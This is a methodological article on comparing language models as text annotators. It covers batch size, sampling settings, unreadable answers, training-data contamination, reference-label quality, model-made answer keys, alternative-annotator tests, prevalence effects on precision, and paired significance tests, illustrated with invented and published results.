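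These results come from one medical review, and its reference labels may slightly favour the two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Two reviewers rechecked a label only when all ten single-item runs of one of these models contradicted it, and they moved five references from "include" to "exclude". A model that had rejected all five would have gained about five points of sensitivity from the correction.

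A team should score each model at the batch size the team plans to use. If the team is free to choose the size, it can try the same few sizes on every model.

### Temperature, reasoning effort and token limits

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely token, which makes its labels more repeatable. But some reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so a team cannot always hold it equal. Fagerberg and colleagues kept the providers' defaults, which were a temperature of 1.0 for the Gemini models and medium reasoning effort for OpenAI's. Many users will deploy models with the default settings, but one provider's defaults may allow far more reasoning than another's.

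Reasoning effort sets how much work a model does before it answers. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low effort and most of the others at temperature zero. Their results therefore rank the models as configured, and higher effort might have changed the order of some that nearly tied.

Reasoning also uses up tokens. In Ibrahim and Zaki's first pass, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3 often spent their whole token allowance on reasoning and returned an empty answer. Under the same limit, both would have scored very badly for a reason unrelated to how well they classify. Ibrahim and Zaki turned reasoning off for Kimi, set it to low for GLM and ran both again. This fixed the empty answers, but Kimi then ran without reasoning while several other models still used it. It would be fairer to raise the limit until no model runs out and record what each one costs.

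### Output format, refusals and unreadable answers

With structured output, the service restricts the model to a list of permitted answers. Ibrahim and Zaki reran Gemini 3.8 Flash this way on all 18 tasks. Its median macro-F1 on the main tasks rose by less than a point, but its score on a task with 114 possible labels rose by 11.4 points. Unreadable answers fell from 34 to 16, but some remained because the model still returned free text in some cases despite the restriction.

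Models differ widely in how often they return unreadable answers. On implicit hate speech, 368 of Mistral Medium's 498 answers were unreadable, compared with four of Claude Opus 5's. Mistral's last place among the 19 language models on that task is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises hate speech. Larger models do not always give fewer unusable answers. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the largest Gemma 3 model gave unusable answers to about 7% of items on two politeness tasks, while the smallest almost never did. On fake news, the smallest gave unusable answers to 34% of items and the largest to almost none.

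Some of these failures are refusals rather than formatting errors. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models to judge people's conduct as good or bad, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes replied that it had too little information to judge. A stricter format would make the model guess in such cases. If the codebook includes "cannot be determined", the program should accept such a reply as a valid label.

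For the rest, the team needs a rule. Suppose a share *u* of a model's answers is unreadable and the model is right on a share *a* of the others:

accuracy if unreadable answers are dropped = *a*

accuracy if they count as wrong = (1 − *u*) × *a*

If 5% of a model's outputs are unreadable and 90% of the rest are correct, the model scores 90% when unreadable outputs are excluded and 85.5% when they are counted as wrong. This 4.5-point gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst models in the invented example.

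The effect is even larger when most of the failures are in one category. Suppose ten of Model A's 14 misses in the invented example, 5% of the sample, were unreadable answers that the team had counted as wrong.

| Invented data | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ten unreadable answers counted as wrong | 0.880 | 0.650 | 0.684 |
| Model A, ten unreadable answers dropped | 0.926 | 0.867 | 0.788 |
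| Model B, every answer readable | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.720 |

Dropping the ten answers removes a quarter of the safety papers from A's score. This puts A ahead of B on F1 as well as on accuracy, even though A labels no more abstracts correctly than before.

Published results show the same gap. On implicit hate speech, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 24 unreadable answers out of 498, about 5%. It was right on 279, which is 56.0% of all items but 58.9% of the readable answers. On features of Indian English, 45 of Claude Fable 5.1's 266 answers were unreadable. Its accuracy is 36.5% if those answers count as wrong and 43.9% if they are excluded, which would bring it within a point of Claude Opus 5. Readers cannot always tell which rule a study followed. Ibrahim and Zaki's appendix says unreadable answers were excluded from all metrics, but their published accuracies for these two cases can be reproduced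 only by counting such answers as errors.

Dropping unreadable answers is safe only if the items that produced them are no harder than the rest, which is unlikely. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 375 unreadable answers across the 18 tasks, 266 came from the hate-speech task. It is best to treat unreadable answers as the pipeline will. The team can retry every model the same number of times, as Fagerberg and colleagues did with up to three attempts, and then apply the pipeline's rule to any answers that are still unreadable. If the pipeline will file a failed abstract under "not safety", the team should score it as "not safety". If a person will label it, the team can leave it out of the accuracy calculation but should add the cost of that person's time. Either way, the team should report the number of failures for each model.

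### Versions, hosts and quantisation

Providers can change a cloud model without announcing it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the exact version and the prompt, but warns that an old version may be hard to recover even with that record. If a team tests one candidate in March and another in June, the first may have changed since its test and the second may have just been updated. Running all the candidates within a few days, on dated versions where the provider offers them, avoids most of this problem.

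Many companies host the same open-weight model, and they can differ in software, length limits and quantisation. Ibrahim and Zaki reached their models through a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Their logs list 30 hosts for GLM 5.3 and one for Claude Opus 5, so GLM's score may be an average over several slightly different configurations. Using a single host for both the test and the pipeline removes this uncertainty.

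Quantisation raises the same choice between identical conditions and equal effort. Running every model at 4 bits, as McLaren and colleagues did, keeps the conditions identical. But the loss of precision may hurt some models more than others, and the resulting ranking holds only for the 4-bit versions. A team that plans to run a model at 4 bits should test it at 4 bits, even if a competing model runs at full precision in the cloud.

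### Labelled data that a model may have seen

A model may have seen the labelled items and their correct labels during training. Its score then partly reflects memory, and it will do worse on new items. If only some of the models have seen the data, the comparison is unfair to the others. The four models that Fagerberg and colleagues compared have different knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end): May 2024 for GPT-5 mini, October 2024 for GPT-5 and January 2025 for the two Gemini models. The Cochrane review first appeared online in 2024, and earlier versions are older, so some of the models may have seen its list of included studies while others had not. Fagerberg and colleagues point out that this matters less for their main question, since they compare each model with itself at different batch sizes. It is a bigger problem for anyone using their results to choose among the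 four.

Having an abstract in a model's training data is much less of a problem than having its label there. If a team labels its own sample and keeps the labels private, no candidate can have memorised them. The training data may still include the older papers. This does no harm if it covers the rest of the collection equally well, but it can make a model look better than it will be on recent papers.

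One way to check is to split the sample at the latest cutoff among the candidates and score each model on the older and the newer items separately. Newer items may simply be harder, so a fall in accuracy proves nothing by itself. What matters is whether one model falls further than another:

extra fall for model X = (X's older score − X's newer score) − (Y's older score − Y's newer score)

A large positive number suggests that memorization helped X. With 200 abstracts the two halves are small, so only a large difference would be informative. For a public dataset, the team can also give the model an item's identification number without its text and ask for the label. A model that does much better than chance must have memorized some of the labels. Doing no better than chance does not rule out memorization, because the model may need the text to reproduce the label.

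### A cheap classifier among the candidates

Even a simple classifier trained on labelled examples belongs on the shortlist. It costs almost nothing to run, always returns a label, and doesn't change unless someone retrains it. The team has no reason to pay for an expensive language model that cannot beat it.

*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested four supervised classifiers and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, on picking the relevant articles for six medical reviews. The classifiers represented each abstract by its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in the others. The classifiers trained on 70% of the articles in each review, and all five models then labelled the remaining 30%.

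Aigner and colleagues used a single human reviewer as the benchmark, with a recall of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.79. On average, Llama matched the human recall but had lower specificity. Three of the classifiers (logistic regression, random forest and support vector machine) missed more relevant articles than the human reviewer but accepted fewer irrelevant ones. They also had higher F1 scores than Llama, although the confidence intervals often overlapped. The fourth, naive Bayes, had the highest recall, but only because it accepted most of the articles. The classifiers took about 40 seconds on a laptop to train and then label the test articles, while Llama took between three and 34 minutes on a university computing cluster.

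The conditions were unequal. The classifiers were trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled articles, while Llama had only the written criteria and one untuned prompt. On the other hand, Llama may have seen the published reviews in training. The study also provides little evidence about today's best language models, which are far stronger than Llama 3.1 8B. But the RoBERTa classifier still beats the best 2026 models on half of Ibrahim and Zaki's tasks, which suggests that training on labelled examples remains competitive.

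To make the comparison fairer, the team can let the language models use the same labelled examples as the classifier, either in the prompt or for revising it. The team must also keep the classifier's training items separate from its test items. In the invented example, the team could split the 200 abstracts into five groups of 40, train a classifier on four groups, use it to label the fifth, and repeat until every group is labelled. Every abstract then has a label from a classifier that never trained on it, and the team can compare those labels with the language models' labels item by item. Each round leaves only about 32 safety abstracts for training, so the classifier may do poorly here and much better once the team has labelled more.

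## What should count as a right answer, and which score should rank the models?

Even when every model has had the same chance to do well, its score depends on whose labels the team counts as correct and how the team combines right and wrong answers into a single number. Either decision can change which model ranks first.

### How people make reference labels

The cheapest method is single coding, in which one person labels each item and any mistakes go into the answer key. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, cite a test of trained researchers who screened abstracts for medical reviews. They found 87% of the eligible studies when one person screened each abstract and 97% when two people did. A single screener's answer key would have marked about one in eight relevant abstracts as irrelevant,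 and models that labelled those abstracts correctly would have lost points.

With a majority vote, several people label each item separately, and the most common label counts as the right answer. Suppose each of three coders is wrong on 10% of items in a two-category task, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8% of items. The improvement over a single coder is usually smaller in practice, because coders who share a codebook tend to mislabel the same difficult items. A majority vote also hides disagreement, since a 2–1 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

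Coders can instead discuss their disagreements until they reach a consensus. Discussion catches misreadings and often exposes a gap in the codebook, but the others may defer to a senior or more confident coder. The labels from before the discussion are worth keeping because they are needed to measure how well the coders agreed independently.

The answer key also depends on which human decision the team treats as correct. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models on the records of three published reviews. In the largest review, the reviewers kept 322 of 21,116 records after reading titles and abstracts, and only 25 after reading the full papers. Either set of decisions could reasonably serve as the answer key. Against the full-text decisions, at least one model per review found every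 relevant record at its best setting, but the highest precision was 5.8%, compared with 17.7% against the title-and-abstract decisions.

### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose a model is truly right on a share *a* of items in a two-category task, and a share *e* of the reference labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

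measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is 85% accurate scores 78%, so a five-point gap shrinks to four. If *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. The models keep the same order on average, but a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

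Label errors also make scores near the top hard to interpret. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a language model wrote the reference labels for 1,065 items, and a model from another family agreed with 96.5% of them. At least 3.5% of the labels are open to dispute, so a score of 97% against these labels can't distinguish a perfect classifier from one that makes mistakes.

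Label errors and model errors are often related, which widens the range of possible scores. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the best and worst cases for diagnostic models scored against imperfect labels, and the same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of items and the labels are wrong on 5%. If the errors never coincide, the model and the labels disagree on 15% of items, so the model scores 85%. If the model repeats every label error, they disagree on only 5%, so it scores 95%.

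A few wrong labels can therefore reverse a close ranking. In the invented example, Model A gets 176 abstracts right and Model B gets 172. A's 176 include 14 that B flagged as safety papers and the coders did not. If the coders were wrong about three of those 14, an error rate of 1.5% across all the labels, the true totals would be 173 for A and 175 for B, and B should have ranked first.

Checking for this takes little work. When there are only two categories, correcting a label changes A's lead only if A and B gave different answers, because otherwise both scores move together. The team can therefore have only the 24 abstracts on which A and B disagree relabelled by a new coder who hasn't seen the old labels or the models' answers. This tests the gap between the two scores, but not the scores themselves.

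### Classifiers that learned from the same coders

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns the habits of the people who labelled them, including their mistakes. If the same people also labelled the test items, repeating those mistakes raises the classifier's score. A language model given only the written codebook doesn't get this benefit. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, calls this an intrinsic advantage for trained classifiers. It may explain part of the lead that an older RoBERTa classifier still holds over the best 2026 models on some tasks.

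Törnberg avoided the problem by choosing a task with a factual answer, guessing a politician's party from a single tweet. In all 11 countries, OpenAI's GPT-4, given no training examples, beat two classifiers that had learned from 5,000 tweets per party. It was right on 93.4% of the American tweets. The drawback of using factual answers is that some tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, contain almost no clue to the party, so even an excellent coder would fall short of 100%, by an unknown amount.

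Most categories, including "AI safety paper", have no factual answer to look up. To compare a trained classifier with language models, a team can have different people label the training and test items. The classifier then can't score higher by learning one coder's habits, though it can still learn mistakes that both groups make.

### Labels made by language models

Some teams have language models write the answer key. A candidate similar to the labelling model may then repeat its mistakes and get credit for them. As an extreme example, suppose the labelling model gets 10 of 200 items wrong. Candidate X is truly right on 180 items, including those ten, so it matches 170 labels and scores 85%. Candidate Y is truly right on 176 but repeats all ten mistakes, so it matches 186 labels and scores 93%, eight points above X, even though X is the better model.

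*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when it used one model's answers to grade others. The grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. An answer key written by one model cannot show that a candidate is better than that model.

ContentBench, a public test of low-cost models, tries to reduce the risk by relying on agreement among three models. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each write half of a set of artificial social media posts about academic papers. The posts fall into five categories, such as genuine praise, genuine critique and sarcastic critique. Those two and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately, and a post entered the test only if all three agreed.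 Haman checked all 1,000 final labels by hand and scored 59 models against them.

The top four models all come from Google, with agreement between 99.2% and 99.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini is fifth at 99.0%. Google and OpenAI each supplied one of the three jurors, and Anthropic supplied the third but has no model in the ranking. That looks suspicious, but belonging to a juror's family is clearly not enough for a high score, since OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano is 45th, with 40.5%, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B is 55th.

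Requiring a unanimous jury also limits how far one juror can favour related models. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the jury would not change any label, since the other two jurors agreed with it on every post. The remaining risks are mistakes that all three jurors made and Haman missed, and posts that are easier for Google's models because a Google model wrote them. These could easily affect the order of the top five, where first and fifth place differ by only eight posts in a thousand, but they could not plausibly explain the gap between 99% and 40%.

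However, three jurors provide less evidence than three independent opinions, because their errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%. With a correlation of 0.21, both are wrong on 0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.9%. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies, and those are the models a team would want on its jury.

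The choice of items can also favour or penalise a family of models. Half of ContentBench consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had misclassified. A related model that makes the same mistakes would do badly on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar test built from items that a panel of models had got wrong, shows that this happens. When it rescored each panel member's family on items chosen without that family, Meta's models gained 0.12 on a correlation scale with a maximum of 1, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained 0.07. GPT-4o-mini's recall of about 26% on ContentBench's hard posts may partly reflect such selection. But several small models from other companies did worse, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini reached 99%.

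Same-family bias may have little effect on a ranking when the judges come from several companies. *CoEval* recalculated its rankings after dropping every judge that shared a maker with the model it was scoring. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016. A team that must use model-made labels can run the same check in minutes if it has kept each judge's answers separately.

Haman describes the ContentBench scores as agreement with a documented procedure on clearly classifiable posts, not as proof that the models match trained human coders. A team could reasonably use the scores to rule out models that miss most sarcasm, but not to choose among the top five.

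### Labels that people set after seeing a model's answer

People who check model-made labels tend to accept them, so the check helps less than one might expect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. Scoring models against these assisted labels, instead of labels from unassisted people, raised F1 by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

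*From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language technology, shows a milder form of the problem. It sorted the workshop's 144 papers into six overlapping topics. One author labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0 did the same separately. All three sets of labels matched exactly on 87 papers. The author then reviewed the other 57 and set the final labels.

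Gupta and colleagues measured the models' agreement with the author before this review, so those figures are not circular. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.51 to 0.89 and was lowest for both models on machine ethics and safety. The final labels are less suitable for scoring the two models because the author reopened a decision only when a model disagreed with it. Every change could therefore move the labels towards a model, and any mistake shared by the author and both models stayed in place.

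People should label the test items before they see any model's output. If the team later looks for labelling mistakes by rechecking items where a model disagreed with the label, it should also recheck some items where every model agreed with the label, and hide the models' answers from the person rechecking.

### Whether the winner can replace a human coder

The top-scoring model may still not be good enough to use. An F1 of 0.70 could be poor on an easy task and excellent on one where people often disagree, because human coders would not score 1.0 against the majority label either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with each human coder in turn. The test needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 items.

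The test leaves out one coder and checks, item by item, whether the model or that coder agrees with more of the remaining coders. Suppose coders 1 and 2 label an abstract "safety", coder 3 labels it "not safety", and the model answers "safety". With coder 3 left out, the model matches both remaining coders and coder 3 matches neither, so the model wins. With coder 1 left out, the remaining two disagree, so the model and coder 1 each match one of them and tie.

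Let *f* be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the left-out coder, and *h* the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that coder if a statistical test supports

*f* > *h* − ε

where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The procedure repeats the comparison for every coder, corrects for the number of tests, and passes the model if it beats at least half of them.

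Raw accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model passes. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time when naming the relationship between two associated words, but it passed because the human coders seldom agreed with one another either. When comparing pairs of chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed, despite a more generous allowance. That task also had fewer items per coder, which makes the test harder to pass. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt.

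The test is less useful for choosing among models. Calderon and colleagues rank models by the average of *f* over all coders, and on tasks with fixed categories this ranking nearly matched the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.92. The test's result also depends heavily on ε. The models failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3, so a team should set ε before it sees the results.

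The basic version can pass a program that never detects a rare category. Suppose 4 of 100 abstracts are about safety and three coders agree on all 100. A program that never flags anything ties with every coder on 96 abstracts and loses on four, so *f* is 0.96 and *h* is 1. The difference of 0.04 is well within even the smallest recommended allowance, so the program passes. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items so that each category counts equally. The program's *f* then falls to 0.5, and it fails.

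A newer version works when different people have labelled different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if this raises disagreement among the three labels by no more than about 10%, after allowing for chance. On an image dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

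Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including recent ones, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with the default prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, and none passed on persuasion. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Neither test can detect a mistake that the model shares with the human coders, and Omar and colleagues advise against using theirs when the coders barely agree with each other.

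### Models with different thresholds

Once the team has settled the labels, it has to choose a score. In the invented example, A has higher accuracy and B has a higher F1, apparently because B has a lower threshold for flagging an abstract. If that is the only difference between them, the comparison has mostly measured their thresholds, which a prompt can change.

Sanghera and colleagues showed how much a prompt's wording can shift a model's threshold for including a study. They wrote five versions of a screening prompt, ranging from neutral to very strongly in favour of inclusion. Stronger wording made the models include more records, which raised recall and tended to lower precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the neutral prompt, and GPT-4o did best with the most extreme one. If they had used only the neutral prompt, they would have compared the models at quite different thresholds.

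Another way to control the threshold is to ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Sciurti and colleagues had each model rate every record from 0 to 100, and included those above a cut-off. At a cut-off of 50 on the largest review, GPT-4o mini found 74.5% of the relevant records and rejected 90.3% of the others. Gemma 2 9B found 89.8% and rejected 79.9%, much like B compared with A. Llama 3.1 8B seemed useless at cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75, because it rejected only about 13% of the irrelevant records. Raising the cut-off to 97, its best value, increased the average of its recall and specificity from 56% to at least 77%.

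A fairer comparison first brings the models to a similar threshold on the development set. The team could revise A's prompt, telling it to flag doubtful cases, until A flags about as many abstracts as B does, and then run both models on the labelled sample. If A now flags 60 abstracts and 36 are about safety, the models do equally well on this score. If 39 of the 60 are about safety, A is better at the task and had only been flagging too few abstracts.

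### When the category is rarer than in the sample

Precision depends on how common the category is, so it can fall sharply when the category is rarer in new material than in the labelled sample. In the invented sample, 20% of abstracts are about safety. Suppose the team applies the models to a collection where only 4% are, close to the 4.2% in the July 2026 count of conference papers, and each model's recall and specificity stay the same. Every 1,000 abstracts would include 40 safety papers and 960 others. A would find 26 of the 40 and raise 60 false alarms, while B would find 36 and raise 144.

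| Invented data | A at 20% | B at 20% | A at 4% | B at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.722 | 0.600 | 0.302 | 0.200 |
| Accuracy | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.926 | 0.852 |
| F1 | 0.684 | 0.720 | 0.413 | 0.327 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.687 | 0.622 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.379 | 0.280 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.794 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.875 |

A now clearly leads on F1, macro-F1 and kappa, where B led before, although neither model has changed. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, stays the same because each of those is calculated from the items in only one category.

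Sanghera and colleagues show the same effect with real data. They tested models from 2024 and earlier on 23 Cochrane reviews, first on 800 records and then on all 119,695 records with abstracts from the reviews' searches. About a third of the records in the smaller set (271) were eligible, though they call that set balanced. The same 271 records made up 0.2% of the full set.

| Model | Precision, 800 records | Precision, all records | F1, 800 records | F1, all records | Balanced accuracy, 800 records | Balanced accuracy, all records |
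|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.925 | 0.096 | 0.869 | 0.172 | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.038 | 0.862 | 0.074 | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.873 | 0.068 | 0.813 | 0.125 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.578 | 0.008 | 0.695 | 0.017 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.458 | 0.004 | 0.628 | 0.008 | 0.697 | 0.710 |

Precision fell to between 0.004 and 0.096, even though every model rejected a slightly larger share of the irrelevant records than before. GPT-4o had a higher F1 than Gemini in the small set but a lower one in the full set. The top model also depended on the score. Claude had the highest F1 in both sets, while GPT-4o had the highest balanced accuracy in both.

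The models were useful despite their low precision. GPT-4o flagged about 6,400 records, including 245 of the 271 eligible ones, so a human reader could skip roughly 95% of the records. The original Cochrane reviewers' precision at this stage was only 0.235, because abstract screening is meant to let doubtful studies through to a full reading.

A team that knows roughly how common the category is in its collection can predict the fall in precision from the labelled sample. With prevalence *π*, recall *r* and specificity *s*:

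expected precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*))

The prediction assumes that recall and specificity will be the same on the new collection. They may differ if that collection contains more borderline papers.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for ranking by balanced accuracy when the labels will serve to compare how common something is in different groups. Their argument rests on Youden's J, which is recall plus specificity minus 1 and always gives the same ranking as balanced accuracy. The share of items that a model flags is

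flagged share = (1 − *s*) + *π* × J

so a difference in true prevalence between two groups shows up multiplied by J. If safety papers are ten percentage points more common in one year than in another, A's flags differ by 5.9 points and B's by 7.5. B therefore picks up the change more clearly. For a reading list at 4% prevalence, though, the same model would bury 36 safety papers among 144 others, and balanced accuracy gives no warning of that.

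### Setting the score from the cost of errors

The team can settle the matter by deciding how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Call that number *c*. The expected cost of a model's errors, per item and measured in false alarms, is

cost = *π*(1 − *r*)*c* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*)

At 20% prevalence this comes to 0.07*c* + 0.05 for A and 0.02*c* + 0.12 for B. The two are equal when *c* is 1.4, so B is the better choice if a miss is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. At 4% prevalence the totals are 0.014*c* + 0.06 for A and 0.004*c* + 0.144 for B, and the break-even point rises to 8.4. A team that would accept five false alarms to avoid one miss should choose B at 20% prevalence and A at 4%.

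Standard scores have a value of *c* built in. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so *c* is 1. Balanced accuracy sets *c* to the number of irrelevant items per relevant one, which is 4 at 20% prevalence and 24 at 4%. Neither is wrong in itself, but a team that picks balanced accuracy for a category at 4% prevalence may not notice that it is treating one missed paper as being as bad as 24 false alarms.

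How the labels will be used usually suggests a sensible value for *c*. If a person will check every flagged abstract, a false alarm wastes a minute or two, while a missed paper is never recovered, so *c* might be 20 or more. If the flags go into a published list unchecked, the two errors may be about equally harmful. Sanghera and colleagues considered misses much worse, since a wrongly excluded study never reaches the final review. They counted unreadable answers as "include", and for GPT-3.5 Turbo they chose a prompt that found every eligible study over the one with the best balanced accuracy. That prompt still excluded about 42% of the records.

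Some teams find it easier to set a minimum, such as a recall of at least 0.85, and then choose the model with the highest precision among those that reach it. In the invented example, that minimum would rule out A unless a new prompt raised its recall. Either way, the team should write down the rule before any model labels the sample. Otherwise, with six scores to choose from, the team could pick one that favours the model it already preferred.

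With more than two categories, a full calculation needs a penalty for every kind of confusion. Few teams will set all of these, but any team can check how much each category contributes to the score. In ContentBench, 600 of the 1,000 posts are sarcastic, so overall agreement mostly measures how well a model spots sarcasm. Meituan's LongCat Flash Chat comes 13th overall but ties for fourth on the half of the test where all five categories are equally common. A team whose texts contain little sarcasm would do better to rank the models on that half.

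## When is one model's lead larger than chance?

In the invented example, Model A labels 176 of the 200 abstracts correctly and Model B labels 172. Model B might have led on another 200 abstracts from the same collection. The team needs to know how easily chance could produce a lead of four abstracts before it treats A as more accurate.

### These abstracts or further ones

Model A did better on these 200 abstracts, and the team needs no statistics to say so. This comparison is enough when the labelled items are the only ones that matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance.

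A team building a pipeline wants to know which model will do better on the abstracts that nobody has labelled. Each model's score depends partly on which abstracts happened to be labelled, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same abstract. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. A fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five, so, as Wang points out, a difference of two means very little.

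*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger "super-population" of possible items. That population is imaginary for a public benchmark, but for a team with a collection to label, it is the collection itself, provided that the team drew its sample at random. If someone picked the abstracts by hand, the formulas below are not reliable for the rest of the collection.

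### The paired comparison

Give each abstract a difference *d*, which is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both wrong. Let *b* be the number of abstracts that only A gets right, *c* the number that only B gets right, and *n* the size of the sample. The average of *d* is A's lead:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Both +1 and −1 have a square of 1, so the average of *d*² is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Subtracting the square of the gap gives the variance of *d*:

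variance = (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²

The standard error is roughly how far the gap in a random sample tends to fall from the gap in the whole collection. It is the square root of the variance divided by *n*, which simplifies to

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With 14 abstracts favouring A and 10 favouring B, the gap is 2 percentage points and the standard error is (√23.92)/200, or 2.4 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from −2.8 to +6.8 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from B being almost three points better to A being almost seven points better.

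McNemar's test (1947) turns the same two counts into a p-value. If the models were equally accurate on the whole collection, each discordant abstract would be as likely to favour A as B. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would then occur by chance 54% of the time, so the exact p-value is 0.54. A would have needed to be right on at least 18 of the 24 discordant abstracts for a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

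The exact version of the test is too cautious, so it misses some real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test wrongly reported a difference 2% of the time on average, below the 5% it allows. They recommend the mid-p version, which takes the exact test's two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%. For A and B, it gives a p-value of 0.42 instead of 0.54, so the difference is still not significant at the 5% level.

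Whether a lead is larger than chance depends heavily on the discordant items, as a real comparison shows. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (Ali, Ahmed and Azim, 2026) tested five language models and 14 trained classifiers on sorting 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms into five medical specialties. The language models scored between 88.3% and 90.3%. The paper reports the discordant counts for four pairs, and the intervals below apply the formula above to those counts. XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual model fine-tuned on labelled examples, SVM is a support vector machine, and Bi-LSTM is an older type of neural network.

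| Leader and rival | Only leader right | Only rival right | Gap in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Grok | 17 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 | 0.035 |
| Grok and XLM-RoBERTa | 39 | 28 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 | 0.22 |
| XLM-RoBERTa and SVM | 38 | 31 | 1.3 | −1.7 to 4.3 | 0.47 |
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 | 22 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 8.3 | 0.001 |

Gemini leads Grok by 11 patients, and Grok leads XLM-RoBERTa by the same margin. The evidence for Gemini's lead over Grok is much stronger, because there were only 23 patients that just one of those two models classified correctly, compared with 67 for Grok and XLM-RoBERTa. A gap of at least 11 between heads and tails is much more likely in 67 coin tosses than in 23.

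### Overlapping error bars

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the paired interval for the gap between them excludes zero. This happens with Gemini, whose interval runs from 87.5% to 92.5%, and Grok, whose interval runs from 85.3% to 90.7%. Many reports give each model its own interval and leave readers to check for overlap, which would make these two models look tied.

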